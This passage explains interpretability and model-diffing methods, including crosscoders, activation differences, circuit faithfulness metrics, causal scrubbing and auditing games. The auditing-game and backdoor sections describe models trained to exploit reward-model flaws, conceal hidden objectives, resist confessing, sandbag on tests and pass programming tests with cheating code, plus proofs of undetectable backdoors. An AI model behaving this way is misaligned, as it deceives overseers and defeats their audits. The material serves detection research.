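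Now suppose a developer changes the 26 in `check` to 29. The function then accepts only 8, because 3 × 8 + 5 = 29, and one byte of the binary is different:

```
before:  83 F8 1A    cmp eax, 26
after:   83 F8 1D    cmp eax, 29
```

`check` is still a single block with no calls, so its counts are the same as before. The change appears only when the tool compares the instructions of the matched functions.

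### When the matching gets harder

Two builds of the same source code can differ almost everywhere, for example if the developer switched compilers. According to *Unleashing the Hidden Power of Compiler Optimization on Binary Code Difference* (2021), BinDiff copes with moderate differences such as swapped registers and reordered instructions. But a compiler may also replace the multiplication in `check` with x + 2x. The tool BinHunt can recognise blocks changed in this way as equivalent by running them symbolically and using a theorem prover to compare the results, though this takes more computation.

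BinDiff and a similar tool, Diaphora, also match functions greedily. Diaphora, for instance, pairs the most similar functions first and then looks for partners among the rest, so an early mistake can cause later ones. *Improved Algorithm for the Network Alignment Problem with Application to Binary Diffing* (2021) found that both tools did well on simple cases but poorly on harder ones. It introduced QBinDiff, which looks for the best overall matching and generally did better at comparing versions of three open-source libraries.

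An analyst can also improve a tool's results by specifying some of the matches. *S12X Patch Diffing with QBinDiff* (2026) compares three pairs of firmware images from before and after an update. QBinDiff worked well only after the analysts forced it to match the interrupt handlers, functions that run in response to hardware events. In a separate three-way comparison with BinDiff, the number of matched functions fell from 968 before the update to 878 after it. Eighty-seven of the deleted functions were the same in all three cases, so the patch seems to have worked largely by removing code.

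### Subtracting weights

The corresponding change to the small network moves its spike from 7 to 8:

ReLU(3x − 25) − 2·ReLU(3x − 24) + ReLU(3x − 23)

At x = 8, the three sums are −1, 0 and 1, so the output is 1. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives −3 for each of the three constants, called biases, and zero for the other six numbers. The program stores its comparison value in one place, whereas the network spreads it over three neurons.

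Subtraction works here because every neuron has kept its place. The same is true when developers fine-tune a model, since they start from its existing weights. But two networks trained separately may have similar neurons in a different order. Here is the original network, which accepts 7, with its neurons rearranged:

−2·ReLU(3x − 21) + ReLU(3x − 20) + ReLU(3x − 22)

It gives the same output as before for every x, but subtracting the weights in order gives five nonzero differences, more than the real change from 7 to 8 produced. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) calls this kind of misalignment a central challenge in comparing the activations of independently trained models.

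The parallel with patch diffing is closest when somebody makes a small change to a model that analysts already know. Even then, fine-tuning can adjust nearly every weight slightly, while a patch usually leaves most functions alone. An analyst who subtracts the weights of two large models may get billions of small numbers and no equivalent of the two leftover blocks. Comparing versions also can't reveal a problem that both versions share.

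### One dictionary for two models

Researchers therefore usually compare activations. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed doing this with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder whose dictionary covers both models, though they called their note preliminary. Both models read the same text, and an encoder turns their activations into a single list of latents, z. Each latent then has one direction for each model. For a base model and the chat model fine-tuned from it, the reconstructions are:

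ĥ_base = D_base·z + c_base

ĥ_chat = D_chat·z + c_chat

If a latent represents something in both models, its direction in each should have a substantial length. If its direction in the base model has length zero, the latent seems to be exclusive to the chat model, and fine-tuning may have added it.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that many of these candidates are artefacts of the crosscoder's training. The original training loss penalises each active latent in proportion to the combined length of its two directions, and this penalty can produce false candidates in two ways.

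The penalty can shrink a weak direction to zero. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model, and the penalty is 0.4 per unit of length. Representing the feature accurately in the base model adds 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 to the loss, while leaving it out adds only the squared error, 0.2² = 0.04. Training therefore removes the base direction, and the feature looks exclusive to the chat model even though both models have it.

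The crosscoder can also split a shared feature in two. One latent with a direction of length 1 in each model adds 0.8 to the sparsity penalty. Two latents, each with a direction of length 1 in only one of the models, add 0.4 each, for the same total. Training therefore doesn't favor the shared latent, and the split makes each model seem to have a feature that the other lacks.

Minder and colleagues detect both problems by measuring how strongly a suspicious latent's chat direction is present in each model's activations, then dividing the base model's strength by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, while a ratio near 1 means the models share it. In the example with strengths 0.2 and 1, the ratio is 0.2. On Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, most of the original crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents failed this test.

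They correct this by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the strongest latents in each batch of text. Shortening a direction then has no benefit, and splitting a feature takes up two of the limited places when one would be enough. This crosscoder had more latents that were truly specific to the chat model, including ones for harmful requests, false statements by the user and questions about the model's own feelings.

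Minder and colleagues also tested whether these latents affect the chat model's output by adding some of them to the base model's activations and passing the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Near the start of a response, the more chat-specific half of the top 3,176 latents closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, and the other half closed 6%. But over whole responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct held at least as much information about the difference as the dictionary did. A crosscoder also can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active on different text.

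### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

When one model is a fine-tuned version of the other, subtracting one model's activations from the other's can be informative. In the small network, for example, both versions output 0 at x = 100, but the old activations are 278, 279 and 280 and the new ones are 275, 276 and 277. Each activation is 3 lower in the new version, and this holds for every whole number from 9 upwards, so an analyst could notice the change without trying 7 or 8.

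Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) report a similar effect in language models in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They studied 33 models fine-tuned for a narrow purpose, such as stating false claims about baking as fact, giving risky financial advice or expressing a love of cats. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens.

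They interpreted these averages mainly by inserting them into a prompt that makes the model output the tokens closest to a given activation, and by adding them to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered ordinary questions. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model trained on financial advice began, "Triple the risk to make returns?"

GPT-5 then tried to work out what each model had been fine-tuned for. In some trials it saw these results, and in others it could only send prompts to the two models:

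| What GPT-5 had | Broad purpose identified | Most details identified |
|---|---|---|
| Activation results and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation results only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 prompts only | 39% | 1% |

The standard for a broad identification was lenient. For a model trained on false facts about baking, recognising the topic was enough.

The researchers argue that such models are unrealistically easy test cases. When every training example has the same theme, a model can do better by representing that theme all the time, which is a form of overfitting. Mixing in unrelated text mostly removed the traces. With equal amounts of themed and unrelated text, GPT-5's average grade no longer exceeded the level for a broad identification. In some cases the mixture also weakened the false beliefs, so the models were not always equally well trained. The broad fine-tuning used to make a chat model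 left little or no trace. The 91% is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work on an ordinary product update. Other studies that test their methods on models with planted behaviours may have the same problem.

Researchers have since combined subtraction with dictionaries. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) trains a sparse autoencoder directly on the differences and compares it with a crosscoder. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing crosscoders struggle with narrow fine-tuning, and changes the training to favour directions that differ between the models. Across ten models, this version isolated latents that caused the planted behaviours, but it only matched methods that don't use a dictionary. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies a system trained to describe single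 activations in words to differences between activations. The results are only trustworthy if the system's descriptions combine in the same way as the activations, so the paper tests whether they do.

### Comparing answers

With only black-box access, an analyst can still compare two models' answers to the same prompts. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,000 prompts from real conversations. For each prompt, a language model listed the differences between the two answers. The researchers grouped similar differences, had a language model summarise each group as a hypothesis, such as "model A uses more tables", and assigned each hypothesis to whichever model showed the behaviour more often. They then tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts.

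When applied to two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, this method revealed style changes that Google had not documented. A direct count confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. In a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the method found the harmful advice, which appeared in only 3.4% of cases. It also found that answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

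However, it failed on a model that researchers had trained to assume its user was a woman. Few of the prompts gave the model a chance to show this assumption, and the model never stated it. A second method, which used a sparse autoencoder to analyse the answers, also failed to detect the assumption. The two versions of `check` are a more extreme case, since their answers differ only for 7 and 8.

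Analysts can also use models' answers to measure how far apart the models are overall. In *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026) converted the answers of 32 models to 10,000 prompts into lists of numbers and measured the distances between them. Models from the same family clustered together, and the families have become more alike over time. An analyst can't tell from a distance alone how two models differ.

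### Models from different families

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) looked for specific differences between models that different companies had trained separately. An ordinary crosscoder favours shared latents, because a latent that helps to reconstruct both models' activations lowers the loss more than one that helps with only one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved some latents for each model and fixed those latents' directions in the other model at zero.

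Comparing Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, the researchers found a latent in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. When they suppressed it, the model would discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. Amplifying a latent in Llama made that model assert American superiority. Earlier work had led the researchers to expect political differences like these. Comparing OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model also turned up an unexpected latent in the OpenAI model, which controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. When they amplified it, the model refused on copyright grounds to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

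These are selected successes, and most of the latents reserved for one model didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. On artificial data with known answers, the method found more of the real differences than an ordinary crosscoder but usually produced more false positives. The results also varied between training runs. The Communist Party latent appeared in all five runs and the American one in four, while latents for narrower topics such as Taiwan appeared in only two or three. The other model has no direction matching an exclusive latent, but it may still have the concept.

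Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a summary of this work, compares the method to reviewing the 50 changed lines in a million-line program. The method is less precise than `diff`, which lists every changed line and nothing else. The summary also suggests that the method might have caught the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. But the comparison would probably have been between two closely related versions of one model, and Jiralerspong and Bricken report that their method can struggle when one model is a fine-tuned version of the other.

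## Testing whether an explanation is right

An explanation of a piece of code or a neural network circuit can sound sensible and still be wrong. Software analysts have several ways to check their explanations, and most of these have a counterpart for neural networks.

The simplest test of an explanation is to predict the output for an input that hasn't been tried. Someone who thinks that `check` tests whether 3x + 5 = 26 can predict that it returns 0 for 1,000, then run it. Getting 0 shows very little, because almost any wrong explanation would lead to the same prediction. A useful prediction would probably fail if the explanation were wrong.

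Patching the program can provide one. Suppose the analyst changes the 26 in the binary to 27. The patched function should then accept 2,863,311,538, because 3 × 2,863,311,538 + 5 wraps round twice in 32-bit arithmetic and gives 27. Without wraparound, the function would reject every integer, since 22 isn't divisible by 3. If it does accept 2,863,311,538, the analyst has almost certainly understood the arithmetic, because someone who thought the function compared x with 7 would have had no reason to try that number.

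Analysts can also rewrite a function from their own understanding and compare it with the original on many inputs, or use a solver to prove that the two always agree. Both methods check what the function does, but not how it does it. Analysts also practise on puzzles with known answers, such as crackmes, which are small programs that people write for others to break, and the challenges in Flare-On, an annual contest that a team of malware analysts, now at Google, started in 2014.

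Sharkey and colleagues describe similar checks for networks. Gao and colleagues used a bracket circuit to make a risky prediction, that long lists would make the model close too few brackets. Rewriting is rarer, but in *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata and colleagues set the weights of an image network's curve detectors by hand. Their versions recovered part of what the network lost when the originals were removed.

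### Removing everything outside the circuit

The usual test of a claimed circuit is to keep the circuit, replace every other activation, and see how much of the behaviour survives. The result is the circuit's faithfulness. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, define it like this:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m measures performance on the task, usually as the score of the right answer minus the score of a wrong one. m(N) is the whole network's performance, m(C) is its performance with everything outside the circuit replaced, and m(∅) is its performance with everything replaced. A faithfulness of 0 means the circuit restores none of the lost performance, and 1 means it performs as well as the whole network.

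The whole network always scores 1, so a circuit should also be small. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) calls this requirement minimality. It also lists completeness, which means that the circuit includes everything the model uses for the task.

The score depends on what the researcher puts in place of the missing activations. Take the small network ReLU(3x − 22) − 2·ReLU(3x − 21) + ReLU(3x − 20) at x = 7, where its activations are 0, 0 and 1 and its output is 1. Here is the faithfulness of two possible circuits, each with a single neuron:

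| Values given to the other neurons | Third neuron only | Second neuron only |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1 | 0 |
| Their values at x = 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Their values at x = 8 | −3 | 6 |
| Their averages over 6, 7 and 8 | −1 | 3 |

For example, with values from x = 8, the first two neurons become 2 and 3, and the third keeps its value of 1. The output is 2 − 6 + 1 = −3. With zeros, the third neuron seems to explain everything, but with values from x = 8, a researcher looking for the highest score would choose the second neuron, which isn't active at x = 7. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that real scores can also leave the range from 0 to 1, and a value above 1 means the circuit outperforms the full model.

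Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identified six choices researchers must make when removing parts of a network, such as whether to replace whole components or only the connections between them. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same choices. When they retested published circuits, including the one for names in GPT-2 small, the scores changed a lot depending on the method.

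Some of this is legitimate, because different methods test different things. If the replacement activations come from sentences with the same structure but different names, they still carry the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to choose the right name. If the replacements are zeros, the circuit also has to determine that a name should come next. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless the researchers report how they removed the rest of the network.

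More worryingly, the score may rank circuits in the wrong order. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of circuits of equal size. They judged the better circuit to be the one that more often gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts (or, on one task about comparing years, the one that was more often correct). Among circuits found by four automatic methods, the worse circuit had the higher faithfulness score in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method.

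The misranking rate again depended on the replacements. In a separate test on the task about years, using circuits that the researchers had made by editing a published one, the score misranked 4% of pairs when the replacements came from other prompts and 53%, slightly worse than chance, when they were zeros. Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to the unfamiliar activations that the circuit receives. They picked 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the original activations, which corrected the order in 96. But their standard for the better circuit also involved replacing activations with values from other prompts, so it may share some of the problem.

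Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts would report the same thing. The study ran 15,840 combinations of published settings on the names task in GPT-2 small and summarised each resulting circuit in a short standard statement of which layers were responsible and how many components were involved. Over half of the combinations produced no acceptable circuit. Among the rest, two circuits chosen at random had different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the next most common to late ones. Even among circuits of the same size, the layers differed in 27% of pairs, compared with 38% for random circuits. This is one researcher's result for one old model and one task, though the field has studied that task more than any other.

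### Causal scrubbing

A circuit can be faithful even if the researcher has misunderstood what its parts do. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, also tests the interpretation. The researcher states what information each activation carries, then replaces the activation with its value from a different input that should be equivalent if the statement is right. If the behaviour changes, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

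Suppose an analyst claims that the third neuron of the small network only signals whether x is at least 7. If so, replacing its value at x = 7 with its value at x = 8, which is 4, should not change the output. The replacement changes the output from 1 to 4, so the claim is false, and the neuron's exact value matters, not only whether it is active.

A larger example comes from a puzzle Stephen Casper set in 2023. He published two trained networks and challenged people to recover the rules behind their training labels. One network sorted images of handwritten digits into two classes. The people who solved that puzzle concluded that the network compared each image with a particular picture of a 1 and with the negative of that picture. Images that closely resembled either went into one class, and the rest went into the other. Of the 200 neurons in one layer, they thought 48 detected the 1, 31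 detected its negative and 121 did nothing.

The solvers first tested this by setting the detectors to zero. The result was confusing because the detectors for the negative normally had a value below zero when they found nothing. Setting them to zero therefore had the same effect as a detection and moved nearly every image into the same class. To avoid this, the solvers used causal scrubbing. They gave the 121 idle neurons activations from random images, and gave each detector its activation from an image that should have affected it the same way. The network kept 93% to 94% of its original labels, and Casper confirmed the solution.

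The full version of causal scrubbing treats every path from the input to the output separately. Miller and colleagues note that this is often impractical because there are so many paths.

Researchers continue to publish puzzles like Casper's and Jane Street's. Bau Lab's *Max of List* (2026) asks people to explain two small transformers that find the largest number in a list. The harder one receives each number as two digits and has to combine them. Because these networks were trained, their makers know the task but not necessarily how the networks do it, so they have to judge each explanation by its evidence. A more objective test requires someone to know the mechanism in advance.

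### The microprocessor and the neuroscientists

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording set up such a test in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They simulated all 3,510 transistors of the 6502, a 1975 processor used in early Apple computers. Engineers understand this chip completely. They had the simulated chip run the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and analysed it with methods that neuroscientists use on brains.

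"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment in which researchers disabled each transistor in a simulated chip in turn and checked whether three video games still ran. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the remaining transistors were essential to only one game, such as Donkey Kong. These transistors carried out simple steps, such as adding two bits, that the game happened to need in the part the researchers ran. A neuroscientist who saw the same result in a brain might wrongly conclude that those transistors were responsible for Donkey Kong.

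Other methods were similarly misleading. The activity of some transistors varied with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although those transistors had nothing directly to do with brightness. When Jonas and Kording looked for patterns across all the transistors, they recovered some real features, such as the clock signal that synchronizes the chip's operations, but these did not come close to explaining how the processor works.

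Jonas and Kording warned against generalising too freely from processors to brains. A brain is slower and far more parallel, and it evolved rather than being designed by engineers. Another objection, specific to neural networks, is that the experiment removed pieces of hardware, while the three games differed in their software. In Olah's table, the processor corresponds to a network's architecture and the program to its weights, so ablating part of a trained network is closer to deleting lines of the game's code.

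This makes the study less damaging to interpretability than it first appears, but the main mistake is still easy to make. A component may do something general even if only one of the three behaviours tested needs it. Testing more behaviours would probably have exposed the error, because other games also need those additions.

### Networks with known circuits

Tracr, which compiles RASP programs into transformer weights, produces networks with known mechanisms. Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind released it in 2023 for interpretability experiments. A researcher can write a program that sorts a list, compile it, and check whether an interpretability method recovers the program's steps.

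Compiled weights don't look like trained ones. Tracr gives each variable separate directions in the residual stream, and many of the weights are exactly zero. A trained network may keep several features in the same neurons and usually has small nonzero weights everywhere. A method could therefore succeed on Tracr's networks because they are unusually tidy, much as the simplifications in the Jane Street puzzle relied on exact duplicates. Lindner and colleagues partly addressed this by compressing compiled networks until variables had to share directions.

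InterpBench (Gupta and colleagues, 2024) trains a network in the ordinary way while also requiring it to follow a chosen circuit, so the weights look more natural but the right circuit is still known. Mueller and colleagues used the same method for one of the models in MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. The other models in MIB are ordinary language models with up to 8 billion parameters, for which nobody knows the right circuit.

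To compare methods on those, they measure the faithfulness of circuits of many sizes and summarise the results in two scores. CPR is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, so higher is better. CMD is the area between that curve and 1, so lower is better, and a circuit is penalised for outperforming the full model. In the earlier example with values from x = 8, the third neuron's score of −3 is 4 away from 1 and the second neuron's score of 6 is 5 away, so the third would do slightly better on CMD.

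These are some of the benchmark's original results. The score for the known circuit is the probability that the method ranks a connection inside the circuit above one outside it.

| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | Names in GPT-2 small, CMD | Hard science questions in Llama 3.1, CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Patching each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | – |
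| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Attribution patching, gradients averaged over several steps | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.37 |

Patching each connection separately gives its exact effect. This method had the best CMD on the names task but did worse than random on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, since the method is slow, but it also can't measure what happens when several connections change together. A method's good faithfulness scores on one model don't guarantee that it will find the true circuit in another.

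The benchmark's other track tests methods for finding where a network stores an intermediate variable. A researcher proposes an algorithm, such as adding two numbers by carrying the one, and a location for one of its variables. The test replaces the activations at that location with those from another sum and checks whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts. A supervised method, which learned directions from examples of the variable, did best overall, while the latents of sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons. When the variable was the carried one in Llama 3.1, the supervised method produced the predicted answer in at most 65% of cases, compared with 99% when the variable was the answer to an easier multiple-choice task. Like Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.1 may add without carrying the one.

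Scores have improved since. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports gains from combining several methods and from discarding connections whose effects varied between examples, although only three teams entered the circuit track. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), a method with modified gradients had the best CMD on three of five tasks for Llama 3.1 and the second best on the other two.

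A higher score doesn't always mean a better explanation. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compares its own method with Matryoshka Attribution, a recent competing method that leads on CPR. On MIB, most of that lead comes from faithfulness above 1, meaning circuits that do the task better than the model they are supposed to explain. So CMD seems the more sensible score for a reverse engineer.

### Auditing games

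Benchmarks like MIB measure whether a method finds the right components, while an auditing game measures whether a person or AI agent using the method reaches the right conclusion about a model.

In the game that Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran in 2025, the hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, which rate a language model's answers during training. The researchers invented about 50 flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and trained a language model on documents describing them. They then trained it to exploit some of the flaws and to conceal its objective. The model also exploited flaws that were described in the documents but left out of this second stage of training.

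The auditors knew that something was wrong with the model but not what. The three winning teams searched the training data, examined the latents of a sparse autoencoder and tried to provoke revealing behaviour. Because they combined these methods and could read documents that almost stated the answer, their success provides little evidence about how useful sparse autoencoders are alone. One effective method, which didn't require access to the activations, was to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The model revealed more in that role.

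People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the teams with an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, so they could repeat the game with different tools. They gave Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests. To do this, they trained the model either on example conversations or on documents describing the behaviour. They then trained it not to confess, again by one of two methods. The agent could always chat with the model, and it succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right:

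| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes many texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model has it write many user messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes many openings for its replies | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering its activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

White-box tools helped on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training against confessing, the tools lowered the rate by about 4 percentage points. Steering towards honesty did the most harm because the steered models confessed to misbehaviour they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating it.

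Individual cases were more encouraging. When the agent could only chat with one model, it found the model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts. It succeeded in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose latents pointed to AI policy, and in 14 of 16 with another white-box tool, which describes activations in words. But two of the tools with helper models reached 15.

In other cases the agent had the evidence but didn't use it. One model cheated on programming tasks with code written only to pass the tests, and the autoencoder showed latents for competitive programming, but the agent still asked generic questions about puzzles. The low scores therefore partly reflect the agent, and a stronger one might get more out of the same tools. The planted behaviours may also be unrealistically easy to find, as with the models that Minder and colleagues studied. Sheshadri and colleagues mention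 that black-box access wasn't enough in a different game, where Taylor and colleagues (2025) trained models to underperform deliberately on tests and the task was to identify them.

### When several explanations pass

In all these games and benchmarks, somebody knows the answer. For an ordinary model nobody does, and several incompatible explanations may pass every test.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network so small that they could list nearly every possible explanation. It had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed the XOR of two inputs, which is 1 when the inputs differ. They found 85 circuits that could each do the task alone. On average, a circuit's neurons could be interpreted as logic gates in 536 ways, each consistent with the activations.

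They also searched in the other direction, starting with two different algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could represent the steps. An algorithm passed only if changing its variables and changing the matching neurons always had the same effect. Both algorithms passed, and together they had 159 perfect matches with the network. When the researchers repeated the experiment with other networks, the number of explanations grew rapidly with the network's size, and fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match.

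*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats this as a statistical problem. A researcher who has more possible explanations to choose from is more likely to find a false one that fits by chance. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which researchers found apparent activity in a dead salmon because they had deliberately left out the correction for testing thousands of locations.

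One response is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. Physicists can describe the same motion with different sets of equations, and Méloux and colleagues accept that an explanation may be good enough if it predicts and controls what a network does. Having several explanations becomes a problem when they disagree about something that matters, such as whether deleting a particular neuron will remove a behaviour, but then an experiment can decide between them. Many of the 85 circuits are probably redundant, like the backup heads in GPT-2 small, and showing that a circuit can do a task alone doesn't show that the full network relies on it. A stricter test that also required the parts left out to make no difference would reduce the number of circuits, though the 159 matches had already passed a demanding test.

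It is also unclear how far the result applies to large models. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity, but the effect levelled off after four gates. As Méloux and colleagues say, anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models should show why.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) presents a way to test whether two models work the same way without having to choose an explanation. The method makes variants of each model by changing parts that don't matter to the task, then compares the activations of all the variants. If the two models use the same algorithm, a variant of one should be about as similar to the other model as to the model it was made from. The score is near 1 if the two groups of variants are indistinguishable and near 0 if they are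 clearly separate.

Sun and Toneva tested this on 600 transformers that checked whether a list contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The transformers used six known algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting. Models with the same algorithm scored high against each other. Models with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and sorting models averaged 0.01 against counting models. On the names task, GPT-2 models resembled one another, as did models from the Pythia family, but scores between the families averaged only 0.13. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. If the method is reliable, a researcher could explain a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one. However, the method requires knowing which parts of a model don't matter. For the names task, Sun and Toneva took that information from published circuits,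 which depend on the same kind of removal tests as faithfulness scores.

### Backdoors that no test can find

A backdoor is a hidden change to a model that lets whoever planted it control the output by altering the input in a secret way. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that some backdoors are undetectable if certain cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe.

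One proof shows that, if secure digital signatures exist, any classifier can be altered so that an analyst with only black-box access has practically no chance of finding an input on which the clean and altered models differ without an unrealistic amount of computing power. An analyst with the weights might still notice the extra computation, just as solvers of the Jane Street puzzle recognised a hash function that they couldn't reverse.

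The other proof covers white-box access, but under much narrower conditions. It shows that no efficient test can distinguish the altered model from a clean one, even if the analyst has all the weights and the training data. The attacker has to carry out the training, and the main proof is for a simple kind of model whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The attacker hides the backdoor in the choice of those numbers. The proof also assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Nobody has proved this, but newer encryption standards rely on closely related assumptions.

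The result from Goldwasser and colleagues rules out a general method that could inspect any model and certify that it has no backdoor. They didn't prove that anyone can hide a backdoor this well in a transformer, or that ordinary training could produce one by accident. In 2024, Goldwasser and other colleagues showed that a defender can still remove a backdoor from some kinds of model without detecting it.
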